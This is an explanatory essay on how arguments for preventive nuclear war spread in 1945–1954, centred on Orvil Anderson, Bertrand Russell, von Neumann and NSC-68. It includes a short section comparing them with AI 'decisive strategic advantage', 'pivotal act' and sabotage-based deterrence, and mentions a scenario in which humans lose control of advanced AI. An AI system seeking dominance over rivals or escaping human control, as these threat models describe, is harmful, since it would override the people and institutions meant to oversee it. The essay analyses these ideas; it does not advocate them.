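# How arguments for striking or moving first spread from thinkers to states: preventive nuclear war and decisive advantage in AI

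## What preventive war, nuclear monopoly and decisive advantage mean

In 1950 the US Air Force removed Major General Orvil Anderson as head of its Air War College after a newspaper reported that he had recommended a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Anderson had insisted that the interview stay off the record. His biographer John Scrivner treats the printed remarks as alleged in *Maj. Gen. Orvil A. Anderson*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

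A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later, although no attack by the other side is imminent. Between 1945 and the mid-1950s, some American philosophers, scientists, officers and officials argued that the United States should fight such a war, or threaten one, while it alone had atomic bombs or at least had many more than any other state. Scrivner calls the idea "not an uncommon concept" in the late 1940s. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who remembered it as a live issue among "a very small but earnest minority" of citizens. These descriptions could both be accurate if the minority was concentrated in places such as the Air War College.

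Some writers now make a similar argument about artificial intelligence. They expect the first state or company to build AI far beyond human ability to gain a lead that no rival can undo, and some of them conclude that the right people should build it first and use that lead. The nuclear and AI proposals are both cases of first-mover action, which means using a temporary lead to settle a rivalry for good, by threat, force or technology.

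### Preventive war and its neighbours

In 1948 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Bombing Soviet atomic plants because the Soviet Union would have its own weapons in a few years would have been preventive war. Giving the Soviet Union three months to open its laboratories to inspectors, and threatening to bomb them otherwise, would have been an ultimatum. Announcing that the United States would answer any Soviet attack with atomic bombs, and then waiting, would have been deterrence. A pre-emptive attack is one against an enemy about to strike. The United States would have made one if, a few years later, it had learned that Soviet bombers were fuelling for a raid and had hit the airfields first.

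A pre-emptive attacker responds to an enemy that seems already to have decided on war, while a preventive attacker chooses both the war and its date. This is why far more lawyers and moralists defend pre-emption than preventive war. An ultimatum demands that a rival do something by a deadline, whereas deterrence demands only that the rival not act. The economist Thomas Schelling later called the use of threats to demand action "compellence". An ultimatum is also close to preventive war, because if the rival refuses, the threatener must fight or back down. Francis Matthews, the US Secretary of the Navy, combined the two in August 1950 when he said that the country should be willing even to start "a war to compel cooperation for peace".

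People at the time used these words loosely, and their arguments sometimes relied heavily on that looseness. Anderson was the main writer of a 1947 official report on the air campaigns against Japan, which held that an enemy commits an act of war when it "builds a military force intended for our eventual destruction". Under that definition, a bomber factory already counts as an attack and every preventive war counts as self-defence. A 1950 editorial in *Air Force*, the Air Force Association's journal (now Air & Space Forces Magazine), defended much of Anderson's reasoning with a story from the Western frontier. A man announces in the public square that he will kill you when you next meet, then practises on moving targets. You shoot him first, and the neighbours decline to call the grand jury. The editorial nonetheless opposed starting any wars, "even preventive ones". The story is persuasive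 because the man has declared his intention and roughly when he will act. A preventive war lacks both, and whether Stalin had declared any such intention was the point in dispute.

Deterrence, too, was less settled than it looks in hindsight. The historian Russell Weigley held that the United States adopted it as military policy after August 1945 because atomic weapons had changed the purpose of force. Gentile argues instead that the war plans of 1945 to 1950 aimed at destroying Soviet industry and winning, and that planners welcomed deterrence as a bonus. If he is right, many officers of the period saw striking first as a question of timing within a war they already planned to win, rather than as a departure from a deterrent policy.

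The case for preventive war depends on a closing window, the belief that today's advantage will soon be gone and that acting later will cost more or be impossible. A little arithmetic shows what else it depends on. Let *C*₁ be the cost of fighting now, *C*₂ the cost of fighting later, and *q* the probability that war comes later if the state waits. Leaving everything else aside, war now is cheaper in expectation only if

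*C*₁ < *q* × *C*₂.

If a later war would be five times as bad as one now, fighting now makes sense only if the chance of the later war, *q*, exceeds one in five. Someone who calls war inevitable sets *q* at 1, and then any worsening of the balance is enough to justify fighting now. Anderson's lectures relied on that condition. According to Scrivner, he always cautioned that a preventive "slap" should come only once diplomacy had failed and war was inevitable. Much of the dispute over preventive war is therefore about *q*, which nobody can observe. The inequality also leaves out, among other things, the wrong of killing people over a forecast and the chance that the defeated country rebuilds, in which case the war only delays the threat.

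The norm against preventive war is the shared belief that starting a war to prevent a future threat is wrong, or is not what one's country does. Someone who holds this belief may refuse to attack even when weighing the likely gains and losses favours attack.

### The monopoly and its end

The nuclear monopoly is the period from July 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The dates that matter most are these:

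- **July 1945:** The United States tests the first atomic bomb, in New Mexico, and in August drops two on Japan.
- **August 1949:** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- **January 1950:** The National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, orders a review of American security objectives, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* recounts. The result is the paper known as NSC-68.
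- **November 1952:** The United States tests a thermonuclear device, which draws much of its energy from fusion and can be far more powerful than the bombs of 1945.
- **August 1953:** The Soviet Union tests a thermonuclear weapon of its own.

The argument for acting first outlasted the nuclear monopoly. The United States kept a large numerical lead for years after 1949, so advocates could move the deadline for acting from the first Soviet bomb to the first large Soviet stockpile, and then to the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Anderson lost his post a year after the monopoly ended.

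### Decisive strategic advantage and the pivotal act

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how proponents of the idea expect AI to produce such a lead. They expect AI systems to take over most AI research first, so that a small lead compounds. The leader then uses its AI for military ends, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, defences that can stop a nuclear strike, coordinated drone swarms or a vast increase in factory output. At that point it can neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself and stop every other AI programme by threat or attack.

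Any of these steps could fail. Research may run short of computing power or energy, for instance, in which case a small lead might not grow. The argument also assumes that the people who build such a system can control it. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine". They contrast it with an "extinction doctrine", which accepts much the same forecast of AI's power but expects humans to lose control. They also describe a "replacement doctrine", which expects AI to take over much human work without letting one power prevail over the rest. Not everyone who wants a lead wants to strike with it. Some hope that a coalition of democracies will pull ahead and then negotiate a non-proliferation agreement with the others, though its bargaining power would depend partly on what it could do if they refused.

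The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949 was never a decisive strategic advantage in this sense. Early postwar studies concluded that the Soviet Union was strong enough to overrun much of Western Europe. The Harmon Report, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff released in 1949, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without appreciably weakening the public's will to fight. Anyone who compares an AI lead with the atomic monopoly therefore has to say whether they mean sole possession of a weapon or the power to dominate a rival.

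A pivotal act is a single action, made possible by advanced AI, that is meant to stop anyone else from later building a dangerous AI. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. His usual example, which he offers as an illustration and not as a plan, is an AI that destroys the world's specialised computer chips. A pivotal act differs from a decisive advantage, which is a position that its holder may leave unused. It also has a wider target than a preventive war, because it has to stop careless friends and private companies as well as an enemy state.

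In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an AI counterpart to nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects.

### What it means for an idea to spread

An idea can be famous and have no effect on a government, or sit in a secret file that no member of the public has read. To say how far an argument for first-mover action has travelled, it helps to separate five stages of adoption:

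1. **Published argument:** someone makes the case in a book, article or speech.
2. **Professional discussion:** members of a strategic community debate it among themselves. A strategic community is a group that thinks about force and security for a living or by vocation, such as scientists, think-tank analysts, military staffs or AI researchers. The 1950 editorial on Anderson belongs at this stage.
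3. **Staff study:** an official body sets people to work out what the idea would involve.
4. **Option put to leaders:** the idea reaches those with the power to order it, as something they could choose.
5. **Adopted policy:** the government commits itself to it.

This scale was devised for this report and is not a standard measure in political science. It records how far an idea has got, but not how it got there. A military staff may reach the third stage without drawing on any published argument, and an intellectual may publish what officers have been telling one another for years. A high stage need not mean approval either, because staffs study many options they would advise against and leaders can refuse the options they receive.

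Tracing how an argument spread is harder, and writers on influence often confuse three findings: that the same words appear in two places, that the same argument appears in two places, and that one group took the argument from another.

A shared word is weak evidence that an argument spread from a thinker to a state, because people can use the same word for different things. When James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, sent the White House a report on the atomic tests of 1946, he wrote in his covering letter of atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack on the United States. Deterrence theorists use that word for a response to an attack that has already happened. A shared argument is stronger evidence, but people who face the same facts often reason alike. Anyone in 1947 who believed that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, and would use it, could arrive at the argument for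 preventive war without reading any philosophy.

Four kinds of evidence together would support the claim that planners took the idea from intellectuals:

- **Contact:** the planners read the thinkers, met them or worked beside them.
- **Timing:** the contact came before the planners held the view.
- **Citation:** the planners named the thinkers or repeated some distinctive step of their reasoning.
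- **No independent route:** the planners would probably not have got there alone.

Anderson's case shows how these tests apply. Brodie, a leading civilian strategist, wrote to him in September 1950, which establishes contact. But Anderson had already been removed from his post, so the letter cannot explain the opinion he was removed for. He could also have drawn on what he learned in 1936–37 at the Air Corps Tactical School, where instructors taught the bombing theories of Giulio Douhet and Billy Mitchell. According to Gentile's notes, Anderson said in an interview in September 1943, almost two years before the first atomic test, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit."

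The last test is the most demanding. The historian Quentin Skinner set a similar condition for any claim that one author influenced another, and conceded that it is very hard to meet. Hyrkkänen goes further in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish critique of the search for influences in intellectual history, and calls such influence practically impossible to prove. That seems too strict for governments, which leave minutes, memoranda and staff lists, but it is a good reason not to claim certainty.

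*Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas* (Jacobs 2013) offers a more workable standard from political science. It requires evidence that decision makers held a particular belief, that the belief shaped their choice, and that the belief did not simply follow from their material situation. For preventive war, one way to test the third requirement is to compare officers who had the same rank, information and rivals but reached opposite conclusions. If the shrinking American lead had been enough by itself to produce the belief, these officers should have agreed.

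Jacobs also explains why the record is misleading. Officials have reasons to make their motives look better than they were, both when they decide and later in their memoirs. Gentile observes that striking first offended an American ideal, so leaders who favoured it tended to be cryptic. A scarcity of documents is therefore weak evidence that nobody held the view. Jacobs recommends looking beyond the moment of decision and tracing how information flowed and how people moved between institutions over the years.

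### How ideas get into government

The best-known account of how ideas move from thinkers to states is Peter Haas's 1992 work on epistemic communities. These are networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a preferred policy. When officials face a technical problem they do not understand, they turn to these experts and adopt their framing of the problem along with their advice. Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control in the same year. In his account, American scientists and strategists developed the theory of arms control around 1960, brought it into government as advisers and officials, and helped to persuade their Soviet counterparts, which led towards the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

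Any such success may instead occur because leaders appoint experts who already agree with them. The experts would then supply reasons for a choice the leaders would have made anyway. Jacobs raises the same difficulty about elected politicians. Voters pick representatives who share their views, so a politician's convictions and self-interest favor the same choices and are hard to tell apart.

Thomas Risse-Kappen's 1994 article *Ideas do not float freely* examines why some ideas succeed. It studies the Western proposals for "common security" that reached Mikhail Gorbachev's circle in the 1980s, and argues that their effect depended on the political institutions that received them. Promoters of an idea have to gain access to a government and then build a coalition strong enough to get it adopted. In a centralised state such as the Soviet Union, access was difficult, but an idea that won over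 the leader could change policy quickly. In the United States, ideas can enter through Congress, the armed services, the press and the universities, but opponents also have many places to block them. In *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations* (2017), Risse looks back on this work and describes such domestic structures as the main variable explaining how much access and influence people outside government have.

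The Air War College was, almost by design, a place where an argument for striking first could find a platform and an audience. Anderson took charge of it in 1946 because he wanted to spend the rest of his career "helping to mold the Air Force of the future" (U.S. Air Force, *Major General Orvil Anderson*). Colonel David Burchinal's *Ideas are Weapons* (1949), published in the Air University's quarterly, described ideas as the most powerful weapons of war and argued that such a college's most important contribution would be to teach officers to think soundly and generate ideas. An argument for striking first would still need a coalition in Washington, where General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, relieved Anderson for challenging the official policy of containing the Soviet Union.

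## The case for acting while only America had the bomb

Anderson's case for striking before the Soviet Union caught up also had civilian defenders. The best known was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison in 1918 over his opposition to the First World War. Between 1945 and 1948 he repeatedly proposed that the West threaten the Soviet Union with war to prevent a worse one.

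Russell began from the claim that the American monopoly would be short. He told the House of Lords in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb "within a few years" and that fusion weapons would follow. Few people outside science agreed. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, expected no Soviet bomb before 1965, if ever (Lackey, 1984, *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*).

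Russell next claimed that two hostile powers with atomic bombs would eventually use them. "Both sides will use atomic bombs, and very little will be left," Russell (1945) wrote to Dora Sanger within a month of Hiroshima. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Russo-American War Would Bring the End of Western Europe* (1947), he said in an Amsterdam lecture two years later that he expected that once Russia had a store of bombs, it would make demands in China, Persia, Greece and perhaps North Africa, which America would resent "probably to the point of risking war".

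Nicolson (1947), in his Spectator column *Marginal Comment*, described a speech in which Russell called resolutions outlawing the bomb "futile". International inspection might stop states from making bombs in peacetime, Russell said, but not once a war had begun. Only a world government that held all the major weapons could prevent that, and the great powers would never consent to one. Somebody would therefore have to force it on the unwilling, and the easiest time to do so was while only one side had the bomb.

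The conclusion depends on every one of these steps. Someone who doubted that an arms race must end in war, for example, could accept the other steps and still see no reason to threaten anyone.

### What Russell proposed

Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes three positions that "advocating preventive war" can describe. The first is that the West should attack regardless of what the Soviet Union does. The second is that the West should demand international control of atomic energy and attack if the Soviet Union refuses, with the advocate expecting it to give in. The third is the same policy, but with the advocate expecting a refusal. The second and third differ only in what the advocate expects, but Perkins thinks this difference matters morally, because someone who expects a threat to work does not believe they are recommending a policy that will lead to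 war.

Russell rejected an outright attack almost as soon as he thought of it. On 1 September 1945 he wrote to his friend Gamel Brenan that only an American war on Russia within two years, followed by a world empire based on the bomb, could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

Seven weeks later, on 20 October 1945, Russell published "Humanity's Last Chance" in *Cavalcade*, a popular magazine. He thought the article urgent enough to send the typescript to the prime minister, Clement Attlee, with a letter dated 9 October. The article proposed a confederation whose members would give up the right to arm and make war on their own account. If the Soviet Union still refused to join after "time for mature consideration", Russell wrote, the conditions for a justifiable war would exist, and a *casus belli*, or ground for war, "would not be difficult to find". Perkins finds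 four such conditions in the article: persuasion must have failed, the war must be winnable without complete exhaustion, the world government must be democratic, and the purpose must be a system that makes later wars less likely.

In the same article, Russell admitted that his plan was "Utopian", since the United States would have to surrender sovereignty too. As a milder alternative, he suggested that the United States might keep its monopoly for the time being and protect any country that joined its alliance and made no bombs. Perkins points out that this anticipated NATO by four years.

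In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which gave Russell a more definite demand to press. The plan would have put atomic energy under an international agency with powers of compulsory inspection, and no member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and Russell now argued that the West should threaten war to make it accept.

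By late 1947 Russell was less hopeful in private. Albert Einstein had asked him to soften an article, and Russell declined in a letter of 24 November. He wrote that the only hope of peace, "and that a slender one", lay in "frightening Russia". He had supported appeasement before 1939 and did not want to repeat the mistake. He also denied having said that Russia was preparing an aggressive war. He said he had implied that it expected to fight a defensive one, and that "the line of action is the same in either case". His argument therefore depended on the danger of two frightened powers with atomic bombs, not on a Soviet plan of conquest.

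Nine days later Russell addressed the Royal Empire Society in London, with Nicolson in the audience. He named three routes to world government: consent, compulsion and a federation of right-minded nations. He dismissed consent as impossible and compulsion as undesirable, and chose federation, but said the federation should tell Russia to join or face war. Nicolson noticed that this brought compulsion back as the last resort, and that it shocked "some of the good liberals present". In the published text Russell was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". If it did not, he thought the world might survive the war, provided it came soon. Within days, N.Z.P.A.'s *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War* brought the plan to newspaper readers in New Zealand. The agency's London correspondent reported that the alliance must be willing to coerce a recalcitrant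 minority, "if necessary even by war itself".

Nicolson had explored a similar idea fifteen years earlier, in a novel where a peaceful country that alone had an atomic bomb could impose peace on everyone else.

Russell's confidence faded in 1948. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February, and in a *New Leader* article in March he repeated the ultimatum but gave "no opinion" on whether the Soviet Union would comply. He went further in a private letter of 5 May to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley who had sent him a paper proposing compulsory inspection. Russell noted that such inspection would legally be an act of war. He wrote that the Red Army could overrun Western Europe as far as the Straits of Dover, that the Soviet Union would send most of the educated population to labour camps, and that the first American atomic bombs would have to fall on Western Europe itself.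 "Even at such a price," he wrote, "I think war would be worth while." He did not think the Russians would yield without war, though he hoped he was wrong.

This is Russell's harshest known statement on the subject, but it is also one of his more patient ones. "Professional strategists", presumably at Britain's Imperial Defence College, had told him that the next two years would be the most dangerous. In a few years, they said, the West would be stronger and Russia would still have no bomb. Russell wrote that it would be "an immeasurable boon" if waiting let the West hold its lines in Germany and Italy. He had become more willing to accept war but less eager for it to come soon, and the strategists had influenced his view of the timing.

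In November 1948, with the Soviet blockade of Berlin in its fifth month, Russell spoke to pupils and teachers at Westminster School. He recommended strengthening the Western alliance until the Soviet government could see that it would lose a war. When somebody asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war, Russell said there were three alternatives if "the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in". The first was war before Russia had atomic bombs, which he said would end fairly swiftly in a Western victory. The second was war afterwards, which he said would also end in victory, but after "frightful carnage". The third was submission, which he dismissed as unthinkable. He said the choice between the two wars was clear to him. The next day's *Observer* ran the headline "Fight Before Russia Finds Atom Bomb".

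### A threat of war or a call for one?

Lackey reads Russell's October 1945 article as "a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war". Russell attached an ultimatum, but it demanded that the Soviet Union abandon its sovereignty, and Lackey thinks a condition so hard to meet is barely a condition. Perkins answers that the Soviet Union would have lost only the right to arm and make war. Russell said elsewhere that it could keep its socialism. Complying would have been humiliating, but far better than defeat in an atomic war.

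Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, goes further and denies that Russell publicly advocated preventive war in any sense. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect that he may face the death penalty unless he confesses. The officer wants a confession, whereas a prosecutor who asks for death at the sentencing hearing wants an execution. Blitz argues that Russell likewise threatened war to get inspection, and that the Soviet government could avoid the war by agreeing. He thinks this distinction holds however likely the Soviets were to refuse.

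The comparison describes Russell's aim fairly but leaves out what he was prepared to do if the threat failed. In a BBC interview in 1959, he said that it might have been necessary "actually to go to war", because "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". That would have been a preventive war, and Russell accepted that his threat might lead to one. His position from 1945 to 1947 seems best described as support for an ultimatum that he expected to succeed, backed by a willingness to fight a preventive war that he hoped to avoid.

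The Marseille letter is harder to fit into Blitz's account, and Perkins's label, a threat expected to fail, suits it better. Blitz treats the letter as a strong expression of personal opinion, provoked by a weeks-old blockade of Berlin. But the full blockade began only in late June, seven weeks after the letter, although Soviet forces had been obstructing some Western traffic since April. Much of the letter is also a sober comparison of dates and military positions.

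Russell's later statements confused matters further. In a letter to The Times of 29 November 1948, he accurately denied having urged "immediate war with Russia" at Westminster School and confirmed that he wanted the democracies ready to use force. He wrote to Ben Blaker the same day that he had spoken without notes and that reporters had not got him quite right. In 1951 he told the *New Statesman* that he had once hoped threats might bring the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported "a preventive atom war" a "Communist invention". Marseille published Russell's 1948 letter to him in 1954. In 1959 Russell told the BBC that it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war, and he later explained his earlier denial by saying he had completely forgotten. In his autobiography he claimed to have given the advice casually, in one letter and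 one speech.

Russell cannot have entirely forgotten the policy, since he had described it in print in 1951. Ronald Clark, one of his biographers, concluded that he was hiding his record. Perkins suspects that he confessed to the milder position to draw attention away from the Marseille letter, and Blitz thinks that years of criticism wore him down until he accepted his critics' wording. The 1951 admission makes it less likely that he was hiding the whole policy, but it is consistent with Perkins's narrower suspicion.

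### Von Neumann, Churchill, Burnham and the atomic scientists

Writers on the period often name several other people alongside Russell. Of these, John von Neumann is the most likely to have wanted war outright. Winston Churchill wanted an ultimatum. James Burnham wanted American supremacy and accepted force as one means to it. Leo Szilard and Harold Urey are better described as having set out the choice.

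Von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician, was a founder of game theory and an important adviser to the US Air Force. He is often quoted as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?", after which he supposedly moved the hour up from five o'clock to one. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a notice of William Poundstone's book of that name, wrongly states that *Life* magazine quoted the remark in 1950. Blitz traces the quotation from Poundstone through Steve Heims's biography to the 25 February 1957 issue of *Life*. In that issue, *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957) reported that von Neumann "was remarking" this in 1950. Clay Blair did not name the occasion or anyone who heard the remark, and von Neumann had died earlier that month.

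The exact words are therefore hearsay, published seven years later. Blair's account of the reasoning behind them is more useful. He wrote that von Neumann believed world government was inevitable but could never come about while Soviet communism dominated half the globe, and that with the Russians it was a question of when, not whether. Russell had much the same premises, but von Neumann's remark left the Soviet Union no way to avoid being bombed. If Blair's date is right, von Neumann was urging an attack on a country that had already ended the American monopoly by testing its own bomb.

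Churchill, who led the opposition in Parliament after July 1945, was most explicit in private. In April 1948 Lewis Douglas, the American ambassador in London, reported to Washington that Churchill thought it was time to tell the Soviet Union to leave Berlin and eastern Germany, or "we will raze their cities". According to an FBI memorandum, Churchill asked the Republican senator Styles Bridges in 1947 to persuade President Truman to bomb the Kremlin. The memorandum is a second-hand account of a conversation, so it is weaker evidence than Douglas's report of what Churchill had told him. In public, at Llandudno in October 1948, Churchill said only that the West would be more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it stated its demands before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

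Burnham, an American political writer and former Trotskyist, published *The Struggle for the World* in 1947. He argued that atomic weapons could not safely remain with rival powers, and proposed a federation led by the United States, which would keep them for itself. He was willing to call the result an empire. He also dated the start of a third world war to April 1944, when Greek forces under British command mutinied in Egypt. A reader who accepts that date no longer has to ask who would be starting the war, and Anderson's broad definition of an act of war had much the same effect.

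The evidence that Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, supported preventive war is weak. The law professor Jules Lobel lists him as a supporter, relying on the historian Marc Trachtenberg. Dannen, who has spent decades researching Szilard, replied in an online discussion that "nothing could be further from the truth". Part of the evidence for Szilard's support is a 1944 letter to Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research. Szilard wrote that there could be no peace if two powers held the bomb without a political union between them, and that it would be imperative to control all "deposits", presumably of uranium, "if necessary by force". He was writing about control of ore, at a time when nobody had yet built a bomb. His postwar articles in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* suggest that he favoured persuasion. In a 1947 article he asked whether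 world government could come without a third world war, and in another he appealed to Stalin to speak directly to the American people.

Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had worked on the bomb project, argued in the same journal in June 1947 that willing countries should set up international control without waiting for the Soviet Union. Einstein made a similar argument. Neither plan depended on giving Moscow a deadline, but a union that leaves a hostile power outside still has to decide what to do when that power builds a bomb.

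### The arithmetic of a closing window

Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the argument that America's window for acting was closing more clearly than many of the argument's supporters did. It conceded that the United States would probably go on making more bombs each month than the Soviet Union, but said the difference would matter less and less because "500 bombs would have as decisive an effect as 50,000". With a couple of hundred bombs, the Soviet Union could destroy the industry America would need in a long war. The American advantage could therefore shrink even while the gap in numbers grew. Time nonetheless concluded that preventive war in 1950 would be "military nonsense". Air Force officers also used the argument that the American lead was shrinking.

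The simple inequality given earlier assumed that a war now would remove the threat for good. To drop that assumption, write the two costs as *C*-now and *C*-later, and the chance of a later war as *p*. The letter *q* now stands for the chance that striking today works, meaning that the rival never becomes a nuclear danger. If the strike fails, suppose that the later war comes anyway. Striking then looks cheaper when

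*C*-now + (1 − *q*) × *C*-later < *p* × *C*-later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war now would do 10 units of harm and a war later would do 100. If a strike is certain to prevent the later war, striking looks less harmful than waiting once the chance of that war exceeds 10 percent. If the strike has only a 70 percent chance of working, its expected harm is 10 plus 30, because a failed strike is still followed by the later war, and the threshold rises to 40 percent. At a 30 percent chance of working, the threshold is 80 percent.

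Dividing both sides by *C*-later shows why the strike's reliability matters so much:

*p* > *C*-now / *C*-later + (1 − *q*).

Advocates emphasized how terrible the later war would be. The worse that war would be, the smaller the harm of a war today is by comparison, but the chance that a strike fails stays the same. Even if the later war would be a thousand times worse than one today, a strike with a 70 percent chance of success makes sense only if the chance of the later war without a strike is above 30 percent.

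The 40 percent threshold depends on the assumption that a failed strike makes the later war certain. If a failed strike left the chance of war unchanged, the threshold would be only about 14 percent. But a country that has just suffered an atomic attack is likely to rearm and want revenge, so the higher figure seems more realistic.

An ultimatum also changes the threshold. Suppose the rival has an 80 percent chance of giving in, and assume for simplicity that giving in does no harm and ends the danger. The threatener then faces the expected loss of 40 only one time in five, so the threshold falls to 8 percent. If the rival has only a 20 percent chance of giving in, the threshold is 32 percent. Russell's position in 1947 and his letter to Marseille differ in this way, which is why his argument depended so much on whether he expected the Soviet Union to yield. The calculation overstates the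 case for ultimatums, because a warned enemy can disperse its forces or attack first, which lowers *q*. Someone who had already decided that war was coming could reasonably prefer to give no warning.

With these costs, a belief that war is inevitable justifies any strike with more than a one-in-ten chance of working. The belief also makes a preventive war look like self-defence. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a paper in the Pentagon's files, suggests that people may say "preemption" when they think war was inevitable and "preventive war" when they think the attacker chose war over peace.

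Russell did not go quite that far on *p*, but he took *q* largely on trust. When a member of the Westminster School audience asked why he expected a short and victorious war, he replied that "some people who knew" had told him so. Lackey argues that these people were wrong, because the United States had at most fifty atomic bombs in 1948 and its bomber crews could not reliably deliver them.

Russell based his estimate of *p* on his view of Soviet intentions. In an April 1948 article for the magazine *Horizon*, which Blitz analyses, he listed six ways the rivalry might end. He ranked an agreement to divide the world between the two sides as the best of those he thought worth considering, ahead of an early war ending in American victory. But he thought the Soviet government was insincere when it spoke of coexistence, so he judged such a division unlikely and wrote that he expected a war. Instead,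 the two sides lived with a rough division of the world for the next four decades.

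## The case against preventive war

Opponents of preventive war could agree with Russell about how dangerous the Soviet Union was. In April 1950, State and Defense Department officials under Paul Nitze finished NSC-68, a policy review begun that January. NSC-68 described a Kremlin design for world domination and warned that the American position was getting worse, but it rejected preventive war.

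In *NSC 68*, a report for the National Security Council, Paul Nitze's group compared four courses: current policies, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of Western strength. The group began its discussion of war with the advocates' argument that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world, and that only expediency kept it from using all its forces. Some advocates added that democracies could not mobilise fully except in the crisis of a war. The group called this "a powerful argument in the light of history", but thought the considerations against war so compelling that the free world would have to prove the argument wrong.

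Nitze's group and other opponents argued that a preventive war would not work, that victory would leave a world nobody could govern, that starting such a war would be wrong, and that the United States could contain the Soviet Union without one.

### What an attack could achieve

In 1950 the United States could take the offensive only with atomic bombs. Nitze's group expected an atomic attack to do great damage without making the Kremlin surrender. Soviet forces could still overrun most or all of Eurasia, and the long war that followed would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe. Russell had foreseen much the same invasion in his letter to Marseille but thought war was worth it. Nitze's group doubted that war would achieve much, writing that even victory would bring the United States "little if at all closer" to winning the ideological conflict.

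This objection depended on the military forces of 1950. As the American stockpile grew, an attack looked more likely to cripple the Soviet Union, but by then the Soviet Union could hit back. Those were the conditions on 11 August 1954, when a reporter asked President Dwight Eisenhower about suggestions of preventive war from "people in high places". In *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1954) defined a preventive war as a "quick police action" that avoided a cataclysm later. He thought nuclear weapons had made such an action impossible. If several cities lay in ruins, with many thousands dead and the transport and sanitation gone, "that isn't preventive war; that is war". He said he would not listen seriously to anyone who came in and proposed it.

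Eisenhower was in effect saying that *C*-now had risen to equal *C*-later in the earlier inequality, *p* > *C*-now / *C*-later + (1 − *q*). If the two are equal, the right-hand side is at least 1, and *p*, being a probability, cannot exceed it. An advocate could have replied that several ruined cities now were still better than hundreds later. Eisenhower did not address that comparison or say whose cities he meant.

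Later in the same news conference, another reporter asked Eisenhower whether his objections were only military. He answered with a story about a monk who had seven reasons for leaving the church. The first was that the church had thrown him out, so nobody needed to hear the other six. Eisenhower said there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else" against preventive war, but the idea was too unthinkable for him to go through them.

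### Who would govern the ruins

General Matthew Ridgway, the army chief of staff from 1953 to 1955, worried about what would follow a victory. On 25 March 1954, officials met to discuss what the United States should aim for if the Soviet Union started a general war (National Security Council, 1954). Ridgway and Admiral Robert Carney, the chief of naval operations, had submitted a joint objection because they feared that using the full American nuclear arsenal would cause chaos and suffering in the Soviet Union such as Europe had not known since the Thirty Years War. They could not see how the United States would cope with such a victory or run a workable occupation. They wanted planners to weigh any attack against these problems and to work out in advance how the allies would enforce peace terms and physically control the defeated territory.

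Eisenhower disagreed "with considerable vehemence", saying that in a total war everything had to be subordinate to winning. One of the draft's aims was a victory that would ensure the survival of the United States as a free nation, and he wanted to cut everything after "victory". He was gloomier than Ridgway about the aftermath. He doubted that nations as people then knew them would still exist, and he believed that every free country that entered the war, including the United States, would come out of it a dictatorship. The council deleted the paragraphs about post-war governments and a new international organisation.

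Eisenhower could set the aftermath aside because he assumed that the United States would fight only in retaliation for a heavy Soviet atomic attack, which would leave it little choice. A country considering a preventive war can choose not to fight, so it has to weigh the dictatorship and chaos of the aftermath. Ridgway and Carney's objection is therefore stronger against preventive war than against the war they were discussing.

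Nitze's group had made a similar point about a desperate surprise attack that the United States might launch after years of isolation. Even if the attack succeeded, they wrote, the country would face "appalling tasks" in restoring order to a continent the Soviet Union had occupied. They thought success in those tasks so unlikely that the only reasonable course was to try other means.

### Why starting it would be wrong

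Nitze's group treated the moral objection separately from the military one. It argued that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans". The public would probably support the war once it began, but the shock of having started it would be "morally corrosive". Many Americans, and proportionately more people in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just or that Washington had tried in good faith to reach a settlement. These doubts would make it harder to build a satisfactory international order after the war.

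These are mostly predictions about how people would feel and behave. Nitze's group treated the objection as decisive, though they did not argue in this passage that killing Soviet civilians over a forecast would be wrong in itself. They wrote that such considerations were "no less weighty because they are imponderable", and ruled out any attack that was not demonstrably a response to a blow "on its way or about to be delivered". That exception allows pre-emption, and the group wanted American forces alert enough to strike, if possible, before a Soviet blow landed. In practice, distinguishing a permitted attack from a forbidden one would depend on how well the United States could read Soviet preparations.

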